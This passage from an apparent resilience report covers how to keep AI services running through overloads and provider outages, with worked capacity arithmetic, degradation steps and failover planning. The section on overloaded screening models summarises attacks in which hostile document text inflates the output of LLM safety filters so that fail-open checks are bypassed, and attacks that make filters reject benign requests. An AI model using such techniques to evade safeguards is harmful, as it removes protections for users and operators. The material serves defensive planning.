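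A gateway can hold requests while a machine starts. Clients still have to wait, though Red Hat describes this as hiding the start-up time from them. If start-up takes five minutes and the queue's timeout is 60 seconds, most of the waiting requests will expire before the machine is ready.

At an illustrative $10 an hour, a spare machine that runs all year costs $87,600. Renting nine extra machines for a 25-hour attack, the length of OpenAI's 2023 incident, costs $2,250. Autoscaling is therefore much cheaper if attacks are rare, but it doesn't help in the first few minutes, while the new machines are starting. A service like the bank's fraud screening, with an RTO of five minutes, needs capacity or a fallback that is already running, whereas the coding assistant can be down until a new machine starts.

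llm-d recommends using queue length to decide when to add machines, because it measures demand that the servers haven't met. Hostile requests also lengthen the queue, so the operator could end up renting machines to serve the attacker. llm-d reports queue length separately for each customer and priority class, which would let an operator add machines only when known customers are waiting. The operator should also cap the number of machines at what it can afford to run for the length of attack in its plan.

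## Reducing the service in steps under overload

While extra machines are starting, or when there are none to rent, an operator can try to keep the service running by doing less work for each request. Engineers call this graceful degradation. It helps only if the reduced service uses less capacity, which is not guaranteed.

### What a smaller model saves

Suppose a service can do 1,000 units of work a second and demand rises to 1,600. The operator sends half the requests to a smaller model that costs one fifth as much to run. The load falls to:

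800 + 800/5 = 960

That is barely within capacity. At 96% utilisation, the mean response time in the simple queue model is 25 times the mean service time. If the operator takes a minute to make the switch, 36,000 units of work pile up (600 per second for 60 seconds), and the spare capacity of 40 units per second takes 15 minutes to clear them.

The calculation also assumes that half the requests make up half the work. If the operator moves just the short, easy questions, and these account for a fifth of the work, the load falls only to 1,344.

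An attacker can cancel the gain by sending more traffic. With half the requests on the smaller model, the load is 0.6 times demand, so the service is full again when demand reaches 1,667. If 800 of the original 1,600 units were hostile, the attacker needs only 8% more traffic to reach that point. If the attacker doubles its traffic, demand rises to 2,400 and the load to 1,440. The operator could then send everyone to the smaller model, which cuts the load to 480. The attacker would then need more than five times its original traffic to fill the service. But every legitimate user would get the weaker model, so the operator still needs limits on each customer.

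Honest users can also cancel the gain by asking again when an answer is poor. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) gives an example in which a strong model takes 100 milliseconds per request and a weaker one takes 60. The weaker model's answers disappoint users 60% of the time, and 80% of those users ask again, so 48% of its answers lead to another request. Each question then takes 1.92 attempts on average, or 115 milliseconds of machine time. The weaker model uses 42% less electricity per question but 15% more capacity. Switching to it increases the queue's growth from 3,300 to 7,300 requests a second.

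With the same 48% repeat rate, the load in the 1,600-unit example would be 1,108 instead of 960. The switch fails if more than one in five of the smaller model's answers leads to a repeat question. An operator should measure the repeat rate before relying on a smaller model.

The result also depends on whose requests the operator moves. Suppose 30% of Sanabria's users have simple tasks, such as turning a file into a table, and rarely notice the difference. Moving only those users before the surge keeps the service just within capacity, whereas moving everyone overloads it. Sanabria's rule is to start with the customers who suffer least for each unit of capacity freed. The model assumes users ask again immediately, and its figures for their behaviour are invented, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

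### When to switch back

An operator who uses the same threshold for reducing and restoring the service will switch back and forth. In the 1,600-unit example, the load exceeds a threshold of 1,000, so the operator switches to the smaller model and the load falls to 960. That is below the threshold, so the operator restores the full service, and the load returns to 1,600 and triggers the smaller model again.

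The return threshold has to be far enough below the trigger to allow for the load saved by the smaller model. With half the requests on that model, the measured load is only 0.6 of what it would be at full service, so a return threshold of 800 would let the load rise to 1,333 when full service resumes. If the operator wants at most 900 units of load after the return, the measured load must first fall to 540 (0.6 × 900). It should also stay at or below 540 for several minutes, so that a brief lull doesn't restore full service too early.

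A threshold can also be too low. In Sanabria's example, ordinary traffic keeps 2,000 requests in progress on the strong model, but repeat questions raise that to about 2,300 on the weak one. If the service returns to the strong model only when fewer than 2,200 requests are in progress, it stays on the weak model indefinitely after the surge ends. An alarm for any reduced level that lasts longer than planned would catch this.

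A service can also change quality gradually instead of switching abruptly. *BrownoutServe* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Under load, the system sends some tokens to merged experts that need less computation. It cuts quality quickly when prefill takes longer than 0.25 seconds, restores it slowly when prefill takes less than 0.20 seconds, and leaves it unchanged in between.

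### A sequence of service levels

The table gives an illustrative sequence for a chatbot with a capacity of 1,000 units a second. Each step adds to the earlier ones. The operator takes the next step when the load stays above 900 for two minutes, and reverses a step when doing so would leave the load below 750 for ten minutes. The last two columns express these thresholds as demand, which is the load the same requests would cause at full service.

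| Step | Load left per 1,000 units of demand | What users lose | Starts when demand exceeds | Ends when demand falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay background jobs | 900 | Prompt results for overnight work | 900 | 750 |
| Shorter replies | 750 | Detail | 1,000 | 830 |
| Less reasoning | 600 | Accuracy on some hard questions | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Tools off | 500 | Live information and actions | 1,500 | 1,250 |
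| Cached answers for common questions | 450 | Freshness and a close fit to the question | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Smaller model for half the requests | 270 | Accuracy, depending on the task | 2,000 | 1,670 |
| Essential customers only | 90 | All service for everyone else | 3,330 | 2,780 |
| Refuse new requests | Only requests in progress | All new service | 10,000 | 8,330 |

At a demand of 1,600, the first four steps cut the load to 800, so nobody has to use the smaller model. The best order depends on the service. A coding agent is nearly useless without tools, so its operator should turn them off much later. Delayed jobs still have to run, so the operator needs spare capacity after the surge.

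**Delaying some jobs** can protect people who are waiting for an answer. *Niyama* (2025) describes a scheduler that moves some requests to a lower priority early in an overload, so that more of the others meet their deadlines.

**Shorter replies** can reduce quality more than expected. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding tool, Claude Code, to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. According to LeadDev, this measurably reduced the quality of the code, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

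**Less reasoning** is the step with the best evidence. *LASER* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a server that stops a model's reasoning earlier as load rises. Average response time was 17% to 38% lower than when the model stopped at a fixed level of confidence, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. When the server was badly overloaded, most replies still missed the 30-second deadline. With eight requests arriving each second and the server able to finish only one every three seconds, 13.6% of replies from one model met the deadline, up from 8.8%. Skipping reasoning completely almost doubled the number of requests the server could finish.

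A deadline can make the quick answer the better one. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor with up to 56 simultaneous requests. A reply of *n* tokens arrives in time only if:

*n* ≤ tokens per second × (deadline − time to first token)

Under heavy load, the longest reply that could arrive within a 45-second deadline fell from about 1,500 tokens to 600. Replies with reasoning had a median length of about 1,260 tokens, and only 1.4% of them arrived in time. Replies without reasoning were seven tokens long and hardly slowed down.

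An overloaded service can sometimes improve accuracy more by spending its limited reasoning tokens on easier questions than on the hardest ones. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) calculated how to divide reasoning tokens between tasks that share a queue. School arithmetic got about 340 tokens per question and competition mathematics got none, because each extra token on the competition problems improved accuracy too little to justify delaying other tasks.

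**Cached answers** suit questions such as what hours a bank is open. An operator must never give one customer a stored answer that contains another customer's data, and should set an expiry date for each stored answer.

Switching to **a smaller model** works best when the operator takes current load into account. *RouteBalance* (2026) compared ways of choosing between models of different sizes. One method ignored load and kept sending 55% of requests to the largest model, so its average response time rose from 5.9 to 14.3 seconds as traffic grew. At equal quality, a method that accounted for load was faster by a median of 23% in light traffic and 60% in heavy traffic.

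An operator can also keep the same model but temporarily reduce the compute it uses. When Hu and colleagues doubled the traffic to their server, 8.6% of tokens missed the latency target during decode, compared with 98.9% on vLLM. They estimate that accuracy fell by at most 3.8%. However, their latency traces come from a modified, slower version of vLLM, and throughput was only 7% to 32% higher than with standard vLLM. *MorphServe* (2025) compresses parts of a model only when the server is busy, which preserved output quality in its tests, while permanent compression reduced quality by 2.3% to 9.5%.

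**Serving only essential customers** relies on the priority classes and reservations described earlier. The operator has to decide who is on the list beforehand, because customers will claim to be essential during an outage.

### Six tested levels at Bing

The most detailed account of such a sequence in daily use is *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It describes an incident from when each part of Bing still reduced its own work independently. A new feature had increased calls to a shared model, and a traffic spike of under ten minutes then overloaded the model in one data centre. The model stayed available, but the services that depended on it kept calling it. Bing's relevance score fell by 1.11 points. The share of repeated searches that gave identical results dropped from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

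Bing now has six levels for the whole product, from full service to the most reduced. Each level sets what every participating service does, and engineers test it on a small share of users before relying on it. A central controller chooses a level every two minutes based on load reports from the services. If the controller fails, each service goes back to reducing its own work.

For one ranking model, the first three reduced levels cut calls by 3%, 7% and 13%, and relevance fell by less than 0.1 points. The last two cut calls by 22% and 29% and lowered relevance by 0.1 to 0.25 points. Switching the model off would have lowered relevance by far more than 0.5 points, the largest drop Microsoft will accept.

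In January 2026, the system handled nine surges of up to 2.38 times the normal peak, and relevance dropped by at most 0.425 points. It is hard to say how much the coordinated levels helped, because in planned tests at about twice the normal peak, relevance fell by at most 0.05 points even without them, although more searches returned no results.

Service can also get worse in ways users notice even when the relevance score stays good. At the mildest level of reduced service, very recent results appeared about 11% less often, and people on mobile phones rephrased their searches 3.5% more often.

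Bing sometimes switches back and forth between levels. When Microsoft took a US data centre offline for more than 30 hours, another lacked capacity for one model and alternated between levels for hours until engineers added capacity. Quality stayed within its limit, so switching is less harmful when every level is acceptable. Microsoft accepts some switching because staying at a reduced level too long costs more revenue.

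Preparing these levels takes weeks or months, and analysing one large service took three months. An operator with less time could begin with the one or two components that run out of capacity first, as Microsoft did.

### When a screening model is overloaded

Fraud detectors, content moderators and safety filters decide whether an item may proceed. If reduced capacity keeps one of them from checking an item in time, the operator can let the item through (fail open), block it (fail closed) or hold it for a later check.

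The bank's fraud model is an example of how to compare the first two options. Letting every payment through costs €5,400 an hour, or 15 cents for each of the roughly 36,000 genuine payments. Refusing a genuine payment almost certainly does more harm than that, so blocking everything is worse. If criminals make ten times as many attempts, the figure rises to €1.50, and blocking large payments might be justified. An average like this is a poor guide when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

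| Choice | When it is defensible | Example | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through | Each mistake is small or reversible, and delay does real harm | Small card payments | Overload the check, then send what it would have stopped |
| Block | One mistake could do grave or permanent harm | An AI agent about to delete a company's files | Overload the check to stop everyone's work |
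| Hold | Waiting does little harm, and there is capacity to clear the queue | First posts by new forum members | Fill the queue until held items are too late to be useful |

One service can use all three. The bank could let small payments through, block transfers to newly added foreign accounts and hold loan applications until the model recovers. Its fixed rules are a compromise between letting everything through and blocking everything, but attackers can target them too. The rules miss twice as much fraud as the model, so a criminal who can overload the model doubles the chance that a stolen card will work. The rules should therefore have their own computing capacity, and the bank should set lower payment limits while it depends on them.

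Microsoft's content filter for hosted language models fails open. According to Microsoft, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes and the response includes an error message saying that the content was not filtered. A customer whose software ignores that message could show unchecked text to the public. A chatbot for children should probably withhold such replies, while an internal tool for summarising invoices could accept them.

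Researchers have shown that attackers can exploit either choice. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studied language models used as safety filters to check what an agent reads and does. Hostile text in a document made these filters write 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. One document could slow other agents that shared the filter, and where the filter failed open, overloading it let attackers bypass the safety check. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes an attack that makes a working filter reject a legitimate user's harmless requests. This attack doesn't require an overload, so extra capacity wouldn't help. Operators should test how often a filter rejects harmless requests, and investigate when one customer's refusals suddenly rise.

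### A recovery that loses most of the data

A system can discard most of its work under overload while its throughput looks normal. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a traffic-monitoring system from several models. A detector finds people and cars in each image, then sends the people to a face recogniser and the cars to a number-plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 32 times as much computation as recognising a face. Their attack alters images slightly so that the detector reports many cars that don't exist.

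The researchers ran ten images, all altered, through a version built with fully trained models. The table shows what happened as they added defences.

| Condition | Images per second | Plate-reading jobs completed | Detections discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 0.578 | 6 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0% |
| Accept only confident detections | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0% |
| Confident detections, processed in batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0% |
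| Batches and a short queue | 0.354 | 304 | 96.7% |
| Confident detections, batches and a short queue | 0.396 | 199 | 96.4% |

Only the short queue restored much of the speed, by discarding whatever didn't fit. It discarded nothing when the images were normal. An operator watching only throughput would see the system recover to between half and two thirds of its normal speed, and might not realise it was missing almost every car.

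Most of the discarded detections were fake, so the 96.7% doesn't measure the share of real cars lost. Li and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the queue would discard real and fake detections at the same rate because it has no way to separate them. But they tested the queue only when every image was hostile. In a separate test without a short queue, altering one image in a hundred halved throughput, from about 0.66 images a second to 0.32.

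They suggest giving each branch of such a system its own work budget, based on its normal share. A flood of false cars would then exhaust the plate reader's budget and set off an alarm, while face recognition continued. They haven't tested this, and real cars would still compete with false ones for the plate reader.

Operators who reduce a service under overload should count what they discard, delay or simplify, and report those counts alongside throughput. Bing's engineers learned this when a shortage of model capacity reduced the service daily in several data centres for more than two weeks. Relevance and error rates stayed within limits, so the problem looked less serious than it was. Microsoft now tracks how often, how far and for how long it reduces the service.

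### Whether to tell users

Users are likely to notice a reduced service and may suspect something worse. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays were making the program appear frozen. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that some users concluded the company was secretly weakening the model to save computing power. Anthropic denied this and said users could change the setting. Fortune (2026) found that customers of some other Anthropic products couldn't, and reported complaints that the change had not been transparent. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. In its account of the episode, the company called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and wrote that users preferred to choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

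This shows that people who depend on a tool want to know when it changes, although it wasn't an emergency measure against overload. With notice, they can postpone an important task or check an answer more carefully. A notice saying that asking again won't produce a better answer for the next half hour might also reduce repeat questions. Nobody seems to have tested that, and some users would probably retry anyway.

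The main argument against a notice, that it tells an attacker the attack is working, is weak because an attacker can already measure response times. The notice also doesn't have to reveal the load, the thresholds or the next step. A better objection is that constant warnings about trivial changes, such as a relevance loss of less than 0.1 points, teach people to ignore warnings.

An operator should tell users whenever a change affects what they can safely rely on, such as when the service uses old information, loses tools, switches to a weaker model or skips a safety check. "Live account data is unavailable, so this balance may be out of date" is more useful than "We are experiencing high demand". Business customers also need each response to carry a label that their software can read, showing which model and service level produced it. The bank's programmers could then accept code from a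 smaller model for a test page but wait for the full model before changing the payment system.

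## Arranging second providers, local models and manual work

Reducing a service in steps helps only while its model is running. When the model fails completely, or customers can't reach it, a substitute has to do the work. This can be the same service in another region (a separate group of data centres), another company's model, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on the customer's own machines, fixed rules, or people. The table compares these substitutes for a customer who has prepared in advance, and gives rough switching times.

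| Substitute | Time to switch | Capacity when many customers switch at once | Data and contract conditions | Cost while idle | Test of equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another region | Seconds to an hour | Uncertain unless reserved | Data may leave the permitted country | Reserved machines | Same requests with one region cut off |
| Another provider | Minutes | Limited by quotas and by other customers | Second contract, approval to send personal data | Minimum spend, upkeep of prompts | Past cases through both models |
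| Local open-weight model | Seconds if loaded, minutes if not | Small, but nobody else can take it | Data stays in house, the model's licence applies | Hardware and someone to maintain it | Past cases, then a load test |
| Fixed rules | Seconds to minutes | Very large | Usually nothing new | Low, mainly updating the rules | Silent run beside the model on live traffic |
| People | Minutes to hours | Limited by who is on duty | Staff need access rights | Standby pay and practice time | Timed work without AI |

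### A second region

Another region is the easiest substitute to arrange because the model, the prompts and usually the contract stay the same. It protects against a power cut or network fault in one region if the other has enough spare capacity. When two regions share the traffic equally and each is 60% busy, losing one leaves the other with 120% of the load it can handle. Two regions must therefore each stay below 50%, and three below 67%, with some extra margin because delays build up near full load.

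On 23 July 2026, a supplier's network maintenance disrupted one of the regions behind ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Errors began at 7:44 Pacific time, and engineers started moving traffic elsewhere at 8:49, according to OpenAI. Service was recovering by 11:16, when the supplier's automatic DDoS protection switched on in more regions and dropped legitimate traffic. The incident lasted until 14:26. A customer with a two-hour recovery objective would have missed that target, even though OpenAI had other regions to use.

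Regions also tend to run the same software and settings. In another incident, OpenAI traced login failures in ChatGPT, the API and Codex to a single configuration update, and a second region with the same update would probably have failed too. Moving traffic is also risky. OpenAI reported that a routing change once sent far too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, overloading it for about 40 minutes. Switching everyone to a small standby region could easily cause the same kind of overload.

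### The outages of 3 September 2026

A second provider helps when a fault is confined to one company, but the other company may have an outage at the same time. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, all had outages within a few hours. The times below come from Xinhua, Notebookcheck, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and a copy of Anthropic's status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

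| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:37 to 5:56 | Claude Sonnet 5 has a separate, brief failure |
| 6:26 | Anthropic reports errors in several other Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 6:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | A routing error locks some users out of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix, but another period of errors follows |
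| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| About 10:05 | Grok recovers |

Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI also apologised to its unnamed "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its chips. None of the three blamed an attack. Google posted no incident for Gemini, although outside monitors recorded about half an hour of API failures, as Tauschek notes in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

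Anthropic, one of SpaceXAI's partners, has rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). It pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Claude's main errors also began within minutes of Grok's. The Memphis outage may well have caused much of Claude's trouble, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't said whether the two were connected. Anthropic also uses other suppliers, and Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok.

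OpenAI's outage is harder to connect to Memphis. ITPro reported speculation that people who couldn't use Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A routing error explains the first errors without a surge, though extra users could have contributed to the second period. Others blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no matching incident in Azure's public history. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that the services could still share a dependency that doesn't appear on any status page.

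No shared cause had emerged by the following day. OpenAI has since marked its incident page "Write-up published", so anyone using the case in a plan should check there for the company's fuller account.

The overlap by itself is weak evidence of a common cause. If the disruptions that Wu counted at Anthropic (about 14 a month, averaging 2.8 hours) and OpenAI (eight, averaging 5.1) began at random moments in a 730-hour month, the expected number of overlaps between the two companies would be:

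14 × 8 × (2.8 + 5.1)/730 = 1.2 a month

Most of those would attract little attention. Three well-known chatbots failing together is much rarer, and Walker (2026) called it unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

Some of Anthropic's customers may not have needed a second provider that morning, because software that could switch between Claude models might have kept working. Sonnet 5 wasn't on the company's list of models affected by the main incident, and by 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing.

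### What a second provider is worth

A provider that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 0.5% of the year's 8,760 hours, or 43.8 hours. If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down together for:

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 = 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year

Some faults take down both, such as a failure at a cloud company that both rent from. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *U* is the fraction of time each provider is down, and *c* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, both are down for this fraction of the year:

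*cU* + ((1 − *c*)*U*)²

If 20% of each service's downtime comes from shared faults, those faults take both down for 8.76 hours, and separate faults that happen to overlap add another 8 minutes. Both services are therefore down at once for about 8.9 hours, around 40 times as long as if their failures were independent.

If only 1% of each provider's downtime came from a shared cause, their expected overlap would triple from 13 minutes a year to 39. Unrelated failures can also overlap more if they cluster at the same time of day. Chu and colleagues found that incidents peaked during working hours on the American west coast. If all of both providers' downtime fell within the same eight hours of the day, unrelated failures would overlap for 39 minutes a year.

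The 20% is an assumption, and a customer can't find the true figure on a status page. It is plausible for two providers on the same cloud, since Wu attributed 27% of developer disruptions with a known cause to cloud suppliers. Tauschek describes how such a shared dependency can stay hidden. In June 2025, a faulty update disabled many Google Cloud services for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several services for almost two and a half hours because one of them relied on outside storage that had failed in the same incident. A company that had bought from both as a safeguard against outages could have lost service from both.

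Even with a 20% common share, a second provider covers about 35 of the 43.8 hours. If each of the 210 extra phone calls an hour costs the bank €5, covering those hours saves at most about €37,000 a year, and less if some of them fall at night, when fewer people call. The bank can compare that saving with the cost of a second contract and the staff time to keep it usable. The comparison leaves out the long outages that would break the two-hour recovery objective, and preventing those may be a better reason to pay for a second provider.

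Delays and failures in switching reduce the benefit of a second provider. The 43.8 hours of downtime amount to about 16 outages, averaging 2.8 hours each. If detecting each one and moving the traffic takes ten minutes, customers lose 2.6 hours of service a year. If the backup also fails to start one time in ten, the bank loses another 3.5 hours. Both losses are far larger than 13 minutes, so a bank with two largely independent providers should make switching faster and more reliable before it pays for a third.

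A third provider with the same weak point would not reduce the 8.76 hours of shared faults either. A local model that shares nothing with the providers and works 99% of the time would cut 8.9 hours of joint downtime to about five minutes. To find out what is shared, the bank can list the cloud, region, login service and network companies behind each option and behind the gateway that chooses between them. It should recheck the list every few months because the companies behind a service can change. For example, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end the agreements between them with 90 days' notice.

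### Moving the traffic

When one provider fails, its customers may all turn to the same few alternatives. In June 2024, Claude and the search service Perplexity went down during a ChatGPT outage, and Perplexity was over capacity because of a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes another Claude outage, during a boycott of ChatGPT that brought Claude many new users. It isn't certain that people switching caused the failure in either case, but operators shouldn't assume that a second provider will have spare capacity.

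A standby account can hit its own limits even when the provider has spare capacity. New accounts often start with small quotas, and following OpenAI's guidance on increasing traffic gradually could spread a large customer's move over an hour. Sending perhaps 5% of everyday traffic to the second provider keeps the account active and exposes broken credentials or prompts early, but reserving capacity for the other 95% requires a contract. The contract also has to allow the bank to send customers' personal data, and lawyers are unlikely to settle that during an outage.

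Automatic retries make an overload worse. If software repeats each failed request three times, a provider that is failing every request receives four times its normal traffic. A circuit breaker prevents this by blocking requests after a set number of failures, then letting through an occasional test request until one succeeds. Random delays between retries also help, because otherwise thousands of clients can retry at the same moment.

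A reasonable rule is to switch providers when HTTP 429 errors persist although the customer's own usage count is well below its quota. This error code normally means that the customer has sent too many requests, but on 2 June 2026 Codex requests failed with it during an outage of over two hours. OpenAI later explained that its systems had rejected the requests incorrectly. Software that always responded to a 429 by waiting would have waited for the whole outage. Switching at every 429 would be easy to abuse, because a customer who had really exceeded one quota would start using up the next.

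If an attack targets the customer's own service, switching to a substitute will send the hostile requests there too. For example, if hostile visitors to a shop's chatbot exhaust the shop's allowance with one provider, automatic switching gives them a second allowance to exhaust, and the bill could double. The shop should apply its per-visitor limits before routing a request to either provider, and give the second account its own spending cap.

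### Why prompts and tools may not carry over

A customer usually refines a prompt by trying it on one model and correcting what goes wrong, so parts of it may suit only that model. The attack prompts in *ThinkTrap*, which mostly failed on unrelated models, are an extreme case. Ordinary instructions in plain language should transfer better, but small differences in the reply can still break software that depends on it. If the bank's program expects only an account category and the new model adds a polite sentence, the program may reject a correct answer.

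Tool calls are harder to move between providers. OpenAI's interface returns a tool's inputs as a string that the customer's software has to decode, whereas Anthropic's returns them as a structured object. A gateway can translate between the formats, but it can't make two models use a tool in the same way. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.3-70B stopped early, which limited the cost of an attack but could leave a legitimate task unfinished.

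Switching mid-task is the hardest case. Tauschek points out that one failed agent request can represent several tool calls and partly completed changes. If an agent has already blocked a lost card and ordered a replacement, a second model that restarts the task might order another. The host has to record each completed action outside both providers and give every order a unique number, so that the bank's systems ignore a repeat.

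The same model can behave differently when a customer rents it from another company. AWS reserves quota for the longest permitted reply, so a high limit on reply length that was harmless at Anthropic could block most of the bank's traffic at AWS.

Safety controls also vary between providers. A customer's software may rely on Microsoft's warning that a reply hasn't been filtered. A provider without the same filter would never send that warning, so the software might treat every reply as checked. Models also refuse different things. A cautious substitute could decline to discuss a stolen card because the question mentions fraud, while a more permissive one might explain how the bank's checks work. The customer should keep its most important rules, such as who may see an account balance, in its own software.

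### Testing whether a substitute is good enough

The simplest test is to run the same past cases through both systems. Suppose the bank tries 400 old chatbot questions, and staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The main model gets 368 right (92%) and the substitute 356 (89%). There are 28 questions that only the main model answered correctly and 16 that only the substitute did. The difference is 3 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is:

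1.96 × √(28 + 16 − (28 − 16)²/400)/400 = 0.032, or 3.2 points

The substitute could plausibly score anywhere from slightly better to 6.2 points worse. If the managers will accept a loss of at most 5 points, they can't approve it yet, even though the difference isn't statistically significant. With 1,600 questions and the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 1.4 and 4.6 points worse, and the substitute would pass.

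Averages can hide rare, serious errors, so the bank should test for those separately. If the substitute handles 300 lost-card reports without a mistake, its true error rate is probably below 1% (3/300). That might be acceptable for a few hours but not for a permanent replacement. The tests should also cover tool calls, requests the model should refuse, and response times at the expected load. The bank has to repeat the tests whenever either provider changes its model.

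### Local models and fixed rules

Local models keep working when the internet connection or every outside provider fails. They are usually weaker than the large hosted models, as Notebookcheck acknowledges, but some now run on ordinary computers. Their main constraint is capacity. The bank's chatbot handles 500 conversations an hour. If each needs 1,000 tokens of output, the model has to write an average of 139 tokens a second. That is slightly more than the peak of 131 that Bhimani and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on one desktop machine. Users would find the replies slow well before the machine reached that peak.

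If the bank used the local model only for lost and stolen cards, and these made up a tenth of conversations, the model would need to produce about 14 tokens a second. One machine could manage that on average, with some room for bursts. Customers with other questions would get stock answers. The model can take over within seconds if it is already loaded, but keeping it loaded means the machine can't do much other work. Someone also has to install security updates and check the model's licence, and a power cut in the bank's own building could stop the local model along with everything else there.

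Fixed rules suit decisions with few possible outcomes, such as whether to approve a payment. They can check thousands of payments a second on ordinary processors, so a sudden increase in traffic is seldom a problem. The bank can run them silently beside the fraud model every day and compare what each would have stopped. Otherwise, it wouldn't notice if criminals changed their methods and the rules would now stop only, say, 20% of fraud instead of 40%.

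### How many people manual work needs

People can handle cases that no rule covers, but they can rarely match a model's volume. If an analyst needs two minutes to judge a card payment, checking 36,000 an hour would take 1,200 analysts. If the bank used its rules to pick out the riskiest 1%, 12 analysts could check those 360 payments an hour. But a customer at a shop till won't wait two minutes, so manual checks are practical mainly for online orders and transfers.

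The chatbot's work is more manageable. At six minutes a call, the 210 extra calls an hour need 21 people. The call centre's existing staff have enough spare time for 60 of those calls, which is the work of six people, so it must find 15 more. If they take an hour to start, 150 customers will already be waiting. The larger team can then only keep pace with new calls, so the queue stays at 150 until the chatbot returns. With 20 extra people instead of 15, the team would clear the queue in three hours.

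A 25-hour outage fills three eight-hour shifts and runs into a fourth. Staffing every shift for the busiest period could take 60 extra people if nobody works more than one shift, though the night shift would need fewer. They would also need telephones, permission to see customer records, and instructions they can read without the AI assistant.

Staff who are out of practice will be slower. If a call takes them nine minutes instead of six, the same 210 calls need 32 people rather than 21. People may also become less accurate after working with AI, but this is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from medicine.

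### Do people lose the skill?

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In some hospitals, an AI system marks suspicious spots on the video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, counting only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a relative fall of about a fifth.

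The result is worrying, but the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that differences between patients, the season or a longer trend could explain some of the fall. It calls the finding an early signal and found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found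 no significant lasting change in either direction.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial's margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. It also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and AI helps particularly with very small ones, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the final phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, even reported better later results from doctors who had trained with AI.

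All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, with or without AI. Call-centre staff could stop answering routine questions once a chatbot takes over, so they might lose more skill. The bank can limit this loss by sending 5% of routine questions to staff on ordinary days. That is about ten calls an hour, or one person's work, and the bank would also learn whether a call still takes six minutes.

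## Detecting an attack, recovering from it and rehearsing

Fallbacks and standby staff help only if somebody notices an overload early enough to use them. Recovery can also take much longer than the attack, because customers' software can keep a service down by repeatedly retrying requests after the attack has ended. A continuity plan therefore needs alarms, a fixed order of response and a rehearsal.

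### Signals worth watching

Operators should compare each signal below with the same weekday and hour in earlier weeks, since an ordinary Monday morning can look like an attack when compared with Sunday night.

| Signal | What a sudden rise can reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | A few requests that each take a lot of computation | A new feature that writes longer replies |
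| KV cache occupancy | Long requests piling up | Customers uploading longer documents |
| Evictions | A full cache and repeated work | A busy hour with many growing replies |
| Slowest 1% of first-token times | A blocked queue that the average hides | A machine that has just started |
| Spend per session | A hostile tool or an agent in a loop | A long but legitimate task |
| Share of work from the ten largest sources | A flood from a few accounts or networks | A large office behind one address |
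| Alerts per source | Chaff | A faulty program at one customer |

A customer of someone else's model can track all of these except cache occupancy and evictions.

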